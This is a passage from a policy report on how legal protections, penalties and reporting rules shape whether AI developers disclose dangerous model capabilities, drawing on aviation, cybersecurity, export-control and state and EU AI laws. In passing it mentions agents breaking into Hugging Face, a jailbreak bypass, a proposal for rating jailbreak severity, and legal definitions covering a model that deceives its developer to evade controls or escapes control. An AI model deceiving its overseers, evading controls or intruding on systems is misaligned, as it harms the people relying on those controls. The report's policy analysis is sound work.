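In the decision rule for understating, a separate recipient or a use limitation lowers pH, the chance that the state acts against a developer after an honest report. A safe harbour or compensation lowers L, what the developer loses if the state acts.

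### Pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports* traces the American system for confidential aviation reports to a 1974 crash investigation that found people in aviation weren't sharing information.

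The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules and punishes pilots who break them. It started a reporting programme in April 1975, then decided that the programme would work much better if the reports went to NASA, which knew aviation well and had no power to suspend licences. NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System on 15 April 1976, according to the pilot-training site Boldmethod.

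FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how a pilot can report a mistake to NASA, such as climbing above the altitude a controller assigned. The pilot describes the mistake on a form that includes a strip with their name on it. NASA time-stamps the strip and returns it without keeping a copy, then deletes anything in the report that could identify the people involved. It sends anonymized reports of urgent hazards to the FAA and publishes regular summaries. The FAA promises not to ask for the original report, and a federal regulation bars it from using the report, or anything derived from it, to punish the pilot.

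The FAA might still learn about the mistake from a controller or a radar record. It can then investigate and formally find a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence if four conditions hold:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot is unqualified.
3. The FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
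4. The pilot can prove that he or she reported to NASA within 10 days. The stamped strip is the proof.

A pilot who does not report a mistake can receive the full penalty if the FAA finds out. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and accident investigators, with the names still attached in both cases.

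NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than 1.5 million reports, according to a count by Boldmethod that is several years old. The FAA says that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA. It is less clear which protection leads people to report. Eisenbraun, in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a law review article, asks whether immunity is the vital provision, and AOPA says pilots often file to qualify for the waiver of penalties. But most people who qualify for the waiver also get the confidentiality and the separate recipient, so we can't tell from the number of reports how many would arrive without one of the three. Pilots probably file some reports as insurance against a penalty, when they doubt that anyone noticed what happened and don't think they have much to teach.

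### Limits on what officials may do

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress wanted the owners of power grids, pipelines and similar systems to tell the government where those systems were vulnerable. The owners worried that attackers, competitors and people suing them would get the information. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 lets a company volunteer such information to the Department of Homeland Security with a written request for protection. If officials agree that the information qualifies, the government can't release it under public-records law. If the company also submitted it in good faith, agencies and private litigants can't use it directly in a civil case without the company's consent.

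Officials may use protected information to secure infrastructure and for a few other purposes, such as criminal investigations and answering Congress. An official who knowingly discloses it without authority can be fired and imprisoned for up to a year, which makes the promise of protection more believable.

The Act protects what a company submits but not the underlying facts. If an inspector independently finds the faulty valve that a company described, a regulator can act on that finding. A company that stays silent faces no penalty under the Act, because the programme is voluntary.

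The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 applies the same approach to evidence of attacks, such as malicious code or the internet address it came from. Congress passed it after discussing with companies and others what protection they would need, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*. A company removes personal details unrelated to the threat, then sends the rest to the government or to other companies. The law exempts the shared information from public-records requests, limits liability for sharing it, and guarantees that sharing doesn't waive legal privilege, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*.

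The law also bars regulators from using what a company shares to regulate or punish its lawful activities, though they may use the information to help write general cybersecurity rules. Officials may also use it to prevent a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm. That exception would alarm an AI developer, because warnings about dangerous models very often concern one of those three harms.

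The law expired after ten years, on 30 September 2025. Congress renewed it about six weeks later until the end of January 2026, let it lapse again for a few days, and then renewed it until the end of September. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) that companies could hardly tell whether they could rely on the law. It was still in force in early December 2026, but only under a stopgap that expires on 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

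Information that a company shared while the law was in force stays protected after the law lapses. A company that discovers an attack during a lapse has to share without the protection or wait. Nobody appears to have measured how much sharing fell during the two lapses, although they come close to a natural experiment on whether legal protection makes companies more willing to share information.

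### A smaller penalty for owning up

Governments can also charge less for a confessed offence than for a hidden one. In the economic model of Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, the discount needn't weaken deterrence. Let p be the chance that the state catches a violator who says nothing, s the fine in that case, and r the fine for someone who reports. A violator who cares only about the average cost reports when

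r < p × s

If the state sets r just below p × s, violators confess. Someone deciding whether to break the rule still expects a penalty of about p × s, whether or not they plan to confess, so the rule deters nearly as well as before.

Suppose a regulator inspects 20 percent of 500 factories each year, an inspection always reveals a violation, and the fine is $10 million. A factory that hides a violation pays $2 million on average, so confessing is cheaper if the fine for those who confess is $1.9 million. If 200 factories have broken the rule, all 200 report, and the regulator has to inspect only 20 percent of the other 300. It carries out 60 inspections instead of 100, and a factory that stays silent still has the same chance of being inspected. Violators whose owners dislike risk also benefit from paying a smaller, certain fine instead of facing a one-in-five chance of a $10 million one.

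The discount must grow as p falls. If inspectors caught only 5 percent of silent violators, r would have to fall below $500,000, which is close to an amnesty and would deter very little. Leniency therefore works best when violators have a real chance of being caught. For AI, that chance is much higher after release than before it.

The Commerce Department, which issued the June order against Anthropic, uses a discount of this kind when it enforces export controls. If a company has shipped a controlled product without a licence and reports itself before the government finds out, the department's guidelines generally halve the starting point for the penalty. Since 2023 the department has also counted it against a company if it deliberately hid a significant violation.

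Prosecutors have a similar policy. In 2024 the Justice Department declined to prosecute MilliporeSigma, a chemical company, after the company reported that one of its salespeople was helping to send biochemicals to China using false documents. It made the report a week after hiring outside lawyers, before it knew all the facts. The salesperson and the organizer of the scheme pleaded guilty.

It is hard to know how many companies the export discount persuades to report, because nobody can count the violations that stay hidden. The evidence from environmental law is better. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied an Environmental Protection Agency programme that reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations. Facilities were more likely to report if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action, and if they had immunity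 for what they disclosed. This fits the theory that people confess because they risk being caught if they stay silent and the penalty for confessing is small.

Leniency would help with AI accidents, such as the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, where a developer may fear fines or lawsuits. It would help less when a developer finds that its model is very good at biology. That developer usually hasn't broken any law, so the state has no penalty to reduce, and the developer is afraid of what officials will do once they know about the model.

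### China's two-day rule

China requires reports and offers almost none of these protections. Under rules that three government bodies issued in July 2021, companies doing business there must report software flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. The duty still applied in 2026, according to Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026*.

Researchers may not publish a flaw before a fix exists unless they coordinate with the product's maker and the ministry. Some of this is normal good practice elsewhere. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* describes the two-day reporting duty as one of the controversial parts. The duty gives the state a working method of attack when the maker may not have started on a repair.

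Alibaba Cloud was the first prominent company to get into trouble under the rules. On 24 November 2021 its engineer Chen Zhaojun reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in a vast number of programs, to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the tool and could fix the flaw. The ministry learned of it from someone else on 9 December, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. Reuters' *China regulator suspends cyber security deal with Alibaba Cloud* (2021) reported on 22 December that the ministry had suspended an information-sharing partnership with the company and would reconsider in six months, depending on the company's internal reforms. This was mild compared with a fine or a prosecution, but it showed every other Chinese technology company that it was expected to report flaws to the ministry.

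*Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), gives the most detailed account of where the reports go. The ministry must pass them to the police ministry and the national computer emergency team. That team runs a database whose partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and a military contractor connected to the hack of the American insurer Anthem. A company that reports a flaw to an industry regulator may therefore also be passing it to Chinese intelligence.

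The evidence that China uses the reported flaws is weaker than the evidence that it has access to them. In 2022, with less than a year of data, Microsoft thought the rule had probably contributed to a rise in Chinese hackers' use of zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* counts 12 Chinese zero-days in 2023, 5 in 2024 and 10 in part of 2025. The security company nevertheless believes that China is stockpiling flaws for a crisis, because disclosures to software makers have declined while the number of people looking for flaws has grown. Herpig's *Not Out of Control* (2026) also concludes that the state saves them for selective use. They may well be right, but a fall in observed attacks could mean either that China is using fewer flaws or that it has become better at hiding, and Recorded Future concedes that it sees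 only some of the attacks.

The loss to the public is easier to see. In its database of flaws in industrial control systems, which run factories and power plants, the emergency team published a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Some of the drop could reflect longer waits for repairs. But a foreign company that was dutifully reporting flaws in its own products said that it received no reports about them in return, and that reports from China had fallen significantly. Cary and Del Rosso infer that at least some makers never hear about flaws the ministry knows of. This is one company's experience, though it is consistent with the drop in published flaws.

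The reports may also help defenders. If Chinese security companies can read them, which Cary and Del Rosso couldn't confirm, the companies can learn to spot attacks before a fix is ready.

The Alibaba penalty gave companies in China more reason to report to the ministry quickly, so China's experience doesn't support the simple claim that fear of the state makes people tell it less. Duo's *How Security Flaws Became a National Resource in China* quotes Cary's explanation that companies still pay researchers for finding flaws and the government has "inserted itself into that process". This hurts software makers and their customers. The NSA's proposed first look at code-breaking results could have the same effect in the United States if the agency kept the results to itself, although so far it has used its knowledge to urge people to change their encryption.

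### Why immunity can't carry over

When a pilot reports having flown at the wrong altitude, the error is already over. The FAA has no use for the aircraft, and the worst it can do is take away the pilot's licence. A developer that reports a dangerous capability still has the model, which the state may want for itself, as the NSA wanted Mythos Preview, or may feel obliged to stop.

Anonymity would do little to protect AI companies that report dangerous capabilities. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands. But if an agency circulated an anonymous report that an unreleased model had found a weakness in widely used encryption, people in the field could name the two or three companies that might have sent it.

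A separate recipient would help more, but the obvious candidates in Washington aren't separate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation belongs to the Commerce Department, which also issues export orders. The NSA breaks foreign codes and might use a reported capability for that work. Congress would probably have to create a counterpart to NASA, with enough skill to judge a frontier model and no power to restrict, buy or exploit one.

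A statute could limit many uses of a developer's report. It could forbid officials to cite the report when they ban the company from federal business, or to pass the details of a flaw to people who plan attacks. But officials would break a promise never to act on any report if they learned that a model on public sale could guide someone through making a pandemic virus, and they would be right to do so. The aviation reporting system avoids this problem by excluding crimes and accidents, but a similar exclusion for AI would leave out the reports that developers are most afraid to file.

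### Narrower promises

Poultry farming is a better comparison than aviation, because a farmer who reports bird flu is certain to lose the flock. The US Department of Agriculture has the birds killed to stop the virus from spreading. It pays the farmer market value for the birds it destroys but nothing for birds that have already died of the disease. Bird flu can kill most of a chicken flock within days, so a farmer loses less money by reporting early than by waiting, even though the department makes no promise of restraint.

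The invented example of the decision rule gives a rough idea of how much compensation an honest developer would need. In it, state action costs $30 billion and is 10 percent likely after an honest report but 4 percent likely after a low one, while understating costs $1.5 billion on average. Suppose the government pays C billion dollars to a developer that reported honestly and nothing to one that didn't. Honesty is then the better choice if

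10% × (30 − C) − 4% × 30 < 1.5

which is true when C is more than 3. A payment of just over a tenth of the loss would be enough, because the developer that hid something gives up the payment as well.

The developer would have to believe it could collect the money, and few inventors under patent secrecy orders have managed to collect compensation. A formula fixed in advance, such as a share of the model's average daily revenue for each day off the market, would spare the developer from proving in court what a forbidden product was worth. The share should be well below 100%, or the developer would have little reason to make a model safe before selling it, just as a fully insured farmer might take less care to keep wild ducks away from the poultry.

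Other promises would restrain how the government acts while leaving it free to act in an emergency.

| Promise | What officials would commit to | What happened in June 2026 | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Written evidence, and time to answer unless harm is imminent | By Anthropic's side's account, 90 minutes and only verbal evidence | Officials call every case imminent |
| Stated thresholds | Published test results that trigger a review | Officials spoke of a bar that Mythos had set but published no measure of it | Developers aim just below the line |
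| Independent review | A check by people outside the agency that gave the order | No court ruled before the order ended | Reviewers lack the skill or the clearances |
| Time limits | The order ends unless officials justify renewing it | The letter set no end date | Officials renew by habit |

Independent review is probably the most useful of these, because the others depend on it. Without a reviewer, officials can decide for themselves that an emergency excuses them from giving notice, or that an order should last another month. The review can come after officials act. For example, they could order a model offline immediately, then have to defend the order within a week before judges who can read classified evidence. Congress would have to provide for such a hearing, since the 2018 export statute exempts these decisions from the usual lawsuits against agencies.

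A time limit reduces the developer's likely loss more directly. If a model earns $50 million a day, an order that officials might leave in place for a year puts about $18 billion of revenue at risk, while a 14-day order puts $700 million at risk unless they justify extending it. Such a limit can become a formality, as the yearly renewal of patent secrecy orders shows. A stricter rule would require new evidence for each renewal and have someone other than those officials decide.

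Whether to publish thresholds is a harder choice. A developer that knows which score will trigger government action can plan for it, but can also aim just below it. Judging a model on several measures at once would make it more difficult to game the threshold.

### A standing process for jailbreaks

The most concrete proposal since the June order concerns jailbreaks. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, set it out in the defence think tank's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) while Fable was still offline.

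He wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the NSA to meet developers every month, to keep track of whether attackers or defenders are ahead. The two agencies would also run a permanent office for incidents. When someone reported a jailbreak, its staff would reproduce the attack, try variations on it and test it against other companies' models. They would then judge how severe it was, inform the rest of the government, and decide when and how to tell the public. Hayum would rate severity on four scales:

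- Universality is how many kinds of forbidden request the trick unlocks, from a single prompt to several unrelated subjects.
- Depth is whether it works for one answer, a whole conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent.
- Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting material is, compared with what people can already get elsewhere.
- Diffusion is how many people can obtain or repeat the trick.

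The response would depend on the rating. For a minor jailbreak, the developer might only patch the vulnerability. More serious jailbreaks could require rebuilding the safeguards, restricting the model to users who prove their identity or, in the most extreme cases, cutting off public access. The government could also help likely victims strengthen their defences.

If Anthropic's description of Amazon's discovery is accurate, the bypass would have rated low on at least two of these scales, because it was narrow and weaker models could have written the code it produced. Officials feared that a better trick would follow, and the office would have tested for one by trying variations on the attack. A patch might have been enough. Even if it wasn't, the two sides would have been arguing about the same test results instead of a telephone call.

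Hayum's proposal would provide much of the notice and something like a threshold, but not the other protections. It sets no deadline for the assessment, provides no appeal or compensation, and wouldn't stop the NSA from using a reported jailbreak for its own purposes. The two agencies in charge would be the ones a wary developer has most reason to avoid. Adding outside reviewers and a statutory limit on how officials may use the reports could fill these gaps without changing the basic design.

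Testing each jailbreak on every company's models would make a company more hesitant to call officials in the hope of getting a competitor's product withdrawn, because officials would then try the same jailbreak on the reporting company's models. Hayum doesn't mention this advantage.

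## Current and proposed AI reporting rules

As of early December 2026, three sets of rules cover what a large American frontier developer tells the authorities about a dangerous model. The federal government runs a voluntary process and keeps its terms secret. California requires reports, and New York will from 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act applies to models on the European market. In the table, a "release report" is the public document, which can be a system card, that both states require with each new frontier model.

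| Question | US voluntary framework | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from 2027) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report? | Several federal agencies | Office of Emergency Services; the public, for release reports | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the public, for release reports | The European Commission's AI Office |
| What may the recipient do with it? | Unclear, since the terms are secret | Send incident reports to federal and state bodies | Send incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies | Enforce the Act, including by restricting or recalling a model |
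| Is it confidential? | Yes, on agreed terms | Yes, except release reports | Yes, except release reports | Yes, with exceptions for enforcement |
| What is the penalty for hiding? | None for silence | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Is there notice and appeal before a restriction? | No | The law gives no power to block a dangerous model | The law gives no power to block a dangerous model | Usually 10 working days to respond; EU courts can review |
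| Who checks that the report is true? | Government testers | Nobody outside the company has to | Nobody outside the company has to | The AI Office can run its own tests |

### The 2023 rule and the Defense Production Act

For a little over a year, the federal government required companies training very large AI models to report to the Commerce Department under President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The initial threshold was 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The reports had to include the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find dangerous abilities.

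The legal basis was section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information needed to administer the Act. The Commerce Department had long used this power to survey defence suppliers. Anyone who wilfully refuses to answer risks a $10,000 fine or a year in prison. Officials must keep an answer confidential if the company asks, unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence.

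Republican critics objected that Congress had passed the Act to get goods made for national defence, but Biden was using it to supervise a commercial technology in peacetime. Defenders could point to the broad wording of section 705 and to the earlier surveys. The objection has more force against continuing reports on safety tests than against a single survey, because a model's ability to help someone grow a virus is mainly a matter of public safety, while the number of chips a company owns is plainly a matter of industrial capacity. Still, a government that plans to rely on a model for defence has some reason to ask how that model can fail.

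Using the Defense Production Act to make developers describe their best models had another drawback for those afraid of seizure, because the Act also let the president compel them to supply those models. Section 705 limits what officials may publish, but it doesn't stop them from using a report to decide what to demand.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but never finalized it, and no court had ruled on the objection.

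### The June 2026 order and its secret framework

A draft of Trump's executive order asked developers to share models voluntarily at least 90 days before public release (Axios, *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models*, 2026). Trump was due to sign a broader version than the final order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other industry figures (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The order he signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House), asks for up to 30 days.

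The order directs the NSA and other agencies to develop classified benchmarks of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can ask for that decision and then give officials access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". Because this review comes before even the limited release to partners, a developer that wanted to give officials the full 30 days and its partners a month's head start would have to hand over the model about two months before the public launch.

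Officials' access is subject to "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, use and disclosure, which could restrict how officials use what they obtain. But the order creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court. It doesn't authorize compulsory licensing, though it leaves agencies' other legal powers intact. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic.

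An official told CBS News on 3 August that the detailed framework was complete (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House showed it to companies the next day but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes models whose weights anyone can download. Officials from several agencies review the covered models, and developers keep each model in a highly secure environment with detailed logs of who uses it.

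The framework also limits employees' access to their company's model during the review, so a developer that takes part loses some use of its best model for up to a month. This loss matters more now that AI writes much of the code at leading laboratories. Officials encouraged companies to bring models that were nearly ready for release, so the government may learn about a dangerous ability months after the developer does.

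Even the companies that were shown the rules had trouble knowing them. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that they couldn't scan or photograph the document and had to rely on memory. One source described the government's definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean". Companies that weren't invited knew even less, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes unhappiness among smaller laboratories.

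Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy of the White House's AI model evaluation framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Keeping the tests secret makes sense because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them. But that doesn't justify hiding the rules on who may see a model or what officials may do with the results. Publishing those rules would make developers more willing to report and would not help attackers.

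The framework has no penalties. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". This probably works for companies that sell to federal agencies or fear export controls. But developers then report to avoid informal penalties from officials, which come without the notice and appeal that a statute could provide.

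The August framework also lacked a process for reporting incidents to the public, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier. A White House official responded only that work with industry to implement the framework was continuing. On 29 September the White House announced a second executive order and an accord with AI companies (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Six companies signed the voluntary accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

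In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force took a firmer line, telling laboratories to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December its chairs and company leaders agreed that the companies would hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that still calls the accord "nonbinding". The six companies also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

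### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, defined as those whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must publish a report summarizing its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

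A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of these:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
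- a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

This wording treats hacking differently from biology. It covers a model that gives a terrorist expert advice on a biological virus, but may not cover one that gives a criminal equally good advice on hacking into a bank, because the criminal is directing the attack. This gap is significant because cyber abilities caused most of the trouble between developers and the government in 2026.

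Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. So discovering that a model is dangerous is not an incident. Axios reports that state laws did not cover what happened at Hugging Face either.

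California's legislators weakened the bill before passing it. An earlier version required annual outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. According to a later Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. The final law requires no audits and allows fines only against large developers, up to $1 million per violation.

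One provision bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including understatements, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Vague wording could break this rule if it misled readers. Not running a test probably wouldn't, because the developer would have made no statement, but a large developer could be fined if it had promised the test in its framework.

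The law does more to keep reports from the public than from the federal government. It exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries from public-records requests. But state officials may forward incident reports to federal officials, and need only "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security first. The law doesn't limit what federal officials may do after receiving a report, and a state would have little power to bind them.

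Federal officials can also keep information from California. A developer may redact its public documents for national security, though it must explain the redaction as far as it can and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If a developer signed a contract with the NSA that barred it from discussing attacks on encryption, the contract could override its duty to report them to the state.

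New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it, and signed the revision the following March, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The revised text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), uses California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident but sets a much shorter reporting deadline. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it did, so the developer can't delay the deadline by putting off a formal conclusion.

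Large developers can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York may also share more than California. Its office can send other government bodies both incident reports and the confidential summaries of risk from internal use. The federal government could therefore learn about a dangerous unreleased model that a developer had disclosed only to New York.

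Both state laws let a developer follow a federal reporting standard instead, if state officials have judged it at least as strict. The voluntary framework would be unlikely to qualify. DWT warns that the two laws are prime targets for a federal challenge, because Trump has ordered agencies to contest state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard. If a challenge succeeded before Congress legislated, American developers could lose their only AI-specific duty in the United States to report dangerous models.

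### Europe's duties

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

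A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details, and following it is a way to show compliance. Developers that sign the safety chapter give the AI Office a report on each model's risks by the time it goes on the market, or an interim report if they need slightly longer. The code's deadlines for a first report on an incident depend on the harm:

| Type of incident | Deadline |
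|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way.

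European fines are large enough to affect whether developers understate. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to fine these developers since 2 August 2026, including for answering its requests with incorrect or misleading information. A company with $60 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to $1.8 billion. In the original invented example, a developer with a 20 percent chance of being caught was $0.3 billion better off on average if it understated. The maximum fine would add $0.36 billion to the average cost of understating, which would make honesty the better choice.

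The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It must normally give the developer at least 10 working days to respond first, except in an emergency, and the developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. Either safeguard would have helped a company facing the June order against Anthropic. The Commission also has no army or code-breaking agency, so it has less reason than the US government to want a dangerous model for itself.

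An American developer might still find it hard to be honest with EU regulators. If the AI Office wanted to test a model covered by an order like June's, which applied to every foreigner, the developer would presumably need a licence from the Commerce Department first. Without one, it could face a European fine for refusing access or an American penalty for granting it.

### What employees and outside testers add

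A company that wants to understate its results has to keep its staff quiet. Suppose 20 employees know about a result that their company is hiding, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 percent. In the invented example, understating was no longer worthwhile once the chance of discovery passed 26 percent, so even very reluctant whistleblowers could deter a company from understating.

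California's law protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it.

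If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can block a dismissal while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on other employees when deciding whether to.

The section doesn't cover leaks to the press. An engineer on another team who comes across the result has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal acts. Staying out of the federal framework is legal, so both the section and the general law may fail to protect an employee who reports only that the company did so. New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, though the state's general labour law protects workers who report substantial dangers to public safety. The EU's whistleblower directive covers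 reports of breaches of the AI Act.

A developer that fears seizure can choose to tell California but not the federal government about alarming results, but it may also worry that its employees will go straight to a federal agency, as they lawfully can. This makes it harder for the company to keep the results secret, but it could also lead executives to tell fewer employees about them, leaving out people who might know how to fix the problem.

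Outside testing is the main remedy when developers avoid learning what their models can do, because it can find abilities that nobody inside the company knows about and whistleblowers therefore cannot reveal. Neither California nor New York requires such testing. In May, the New York state senator behind the RAISE amendments introduced *Senate Bill 10373* (2026), which would require third parties to verify developers' compliance. Signatories of the European code must generally use independent outside evaluators, except when a model is no riskier than one already assessed or no qualified evaluator is available.

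Six companies promised to hire auditors by 31 December, and those auditors could add a similar check. But a company that picks and pays its own auditor can avoid strict ones. A developer afraid of what officials might do would also be less likely to choose an auditor that had to report alarming results to the government.

### One finding under two regimes

Suppose a large developer plans to release a model in 30 days. Its testers find that the model can break into bank networks and shut them down without human help, and they judge that a single attack could cause more than $1 billion in damage.

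Under the federal framework, the developer doesn't have to tell anyone. If it takes part, it asks whether the model is covered, and the NSA's director decides based on classified tests. A full review would take the whole month, and any early access for trusted partners would come afterwards, so the developer would probably have to postpone the public launch. Its staff would also have limited access to the model just when they needed to improve its safeguards. Officials might then accept the launch, ask for a limited one, as they did with OpenAI, or impose an export control, as they did with Anthropic. The developer would have no right to a hearing first.

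The developer breaks no rule of the framework by saying nothing, but knowingly making a materially false statement to federal officials is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. A developer that wanted to hide the result would therefore be safer staying out of the process than joining it and playing the result down, so a voluntary system may miss the most important reports.

Under California's law, the 15-day deadline doesn't apply, because the model has harmed nobody. If the developer has assessed the danger of using the model internally, it has to include that assessment in its next summary to the Office of Emergency Services, which might not be due for almost three months. On the day of release, it has to publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results. It could leave out how the attacks work, but it couldn't mislead the public about the danger.

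California counts giving a model to any third party for use as deployment, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The developer would therefore have to publish a report even if it released the model only to selected companies, as with Mythos Preview. A review by government testers would not trigger this requirement. If the developer cancelled the release and used the model only internally, the public might never find out.

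If the developer hid the result and California discovered it, the maximum fine would be $1 million per violation. In the invented example, understating the result avoids an average loss of $1.8 billion, so the fine alone would not deter the developer, even if discovery were certain. The law probably deters more by protecting employees and through the damage a public lawsuit would do to a company's reputation.

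California's law requires developers to warn about dangerous capabilities but doesn't protect them from the federal response, such as an export order. A developer's best option would probably be to brief federal officials before publishing the release report, so that they don't learn of the danger from it, and to delay the launch long enough to fix what the officials find.

### Bills before Congress

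*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious proposals that would replace the federal framework with binding rules. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none is law. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) examines a fourth proposal, which Anthropic has circulated.

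| Proposal | Who would test models | How the government could stop one | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | Commerce Department order | Stronger ones survive |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Refusing approval before release | Stronger ones survive |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Department order | Stronger ones survive |
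| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators that certify themselves | A federal court order | Most frontier AI laws fall |

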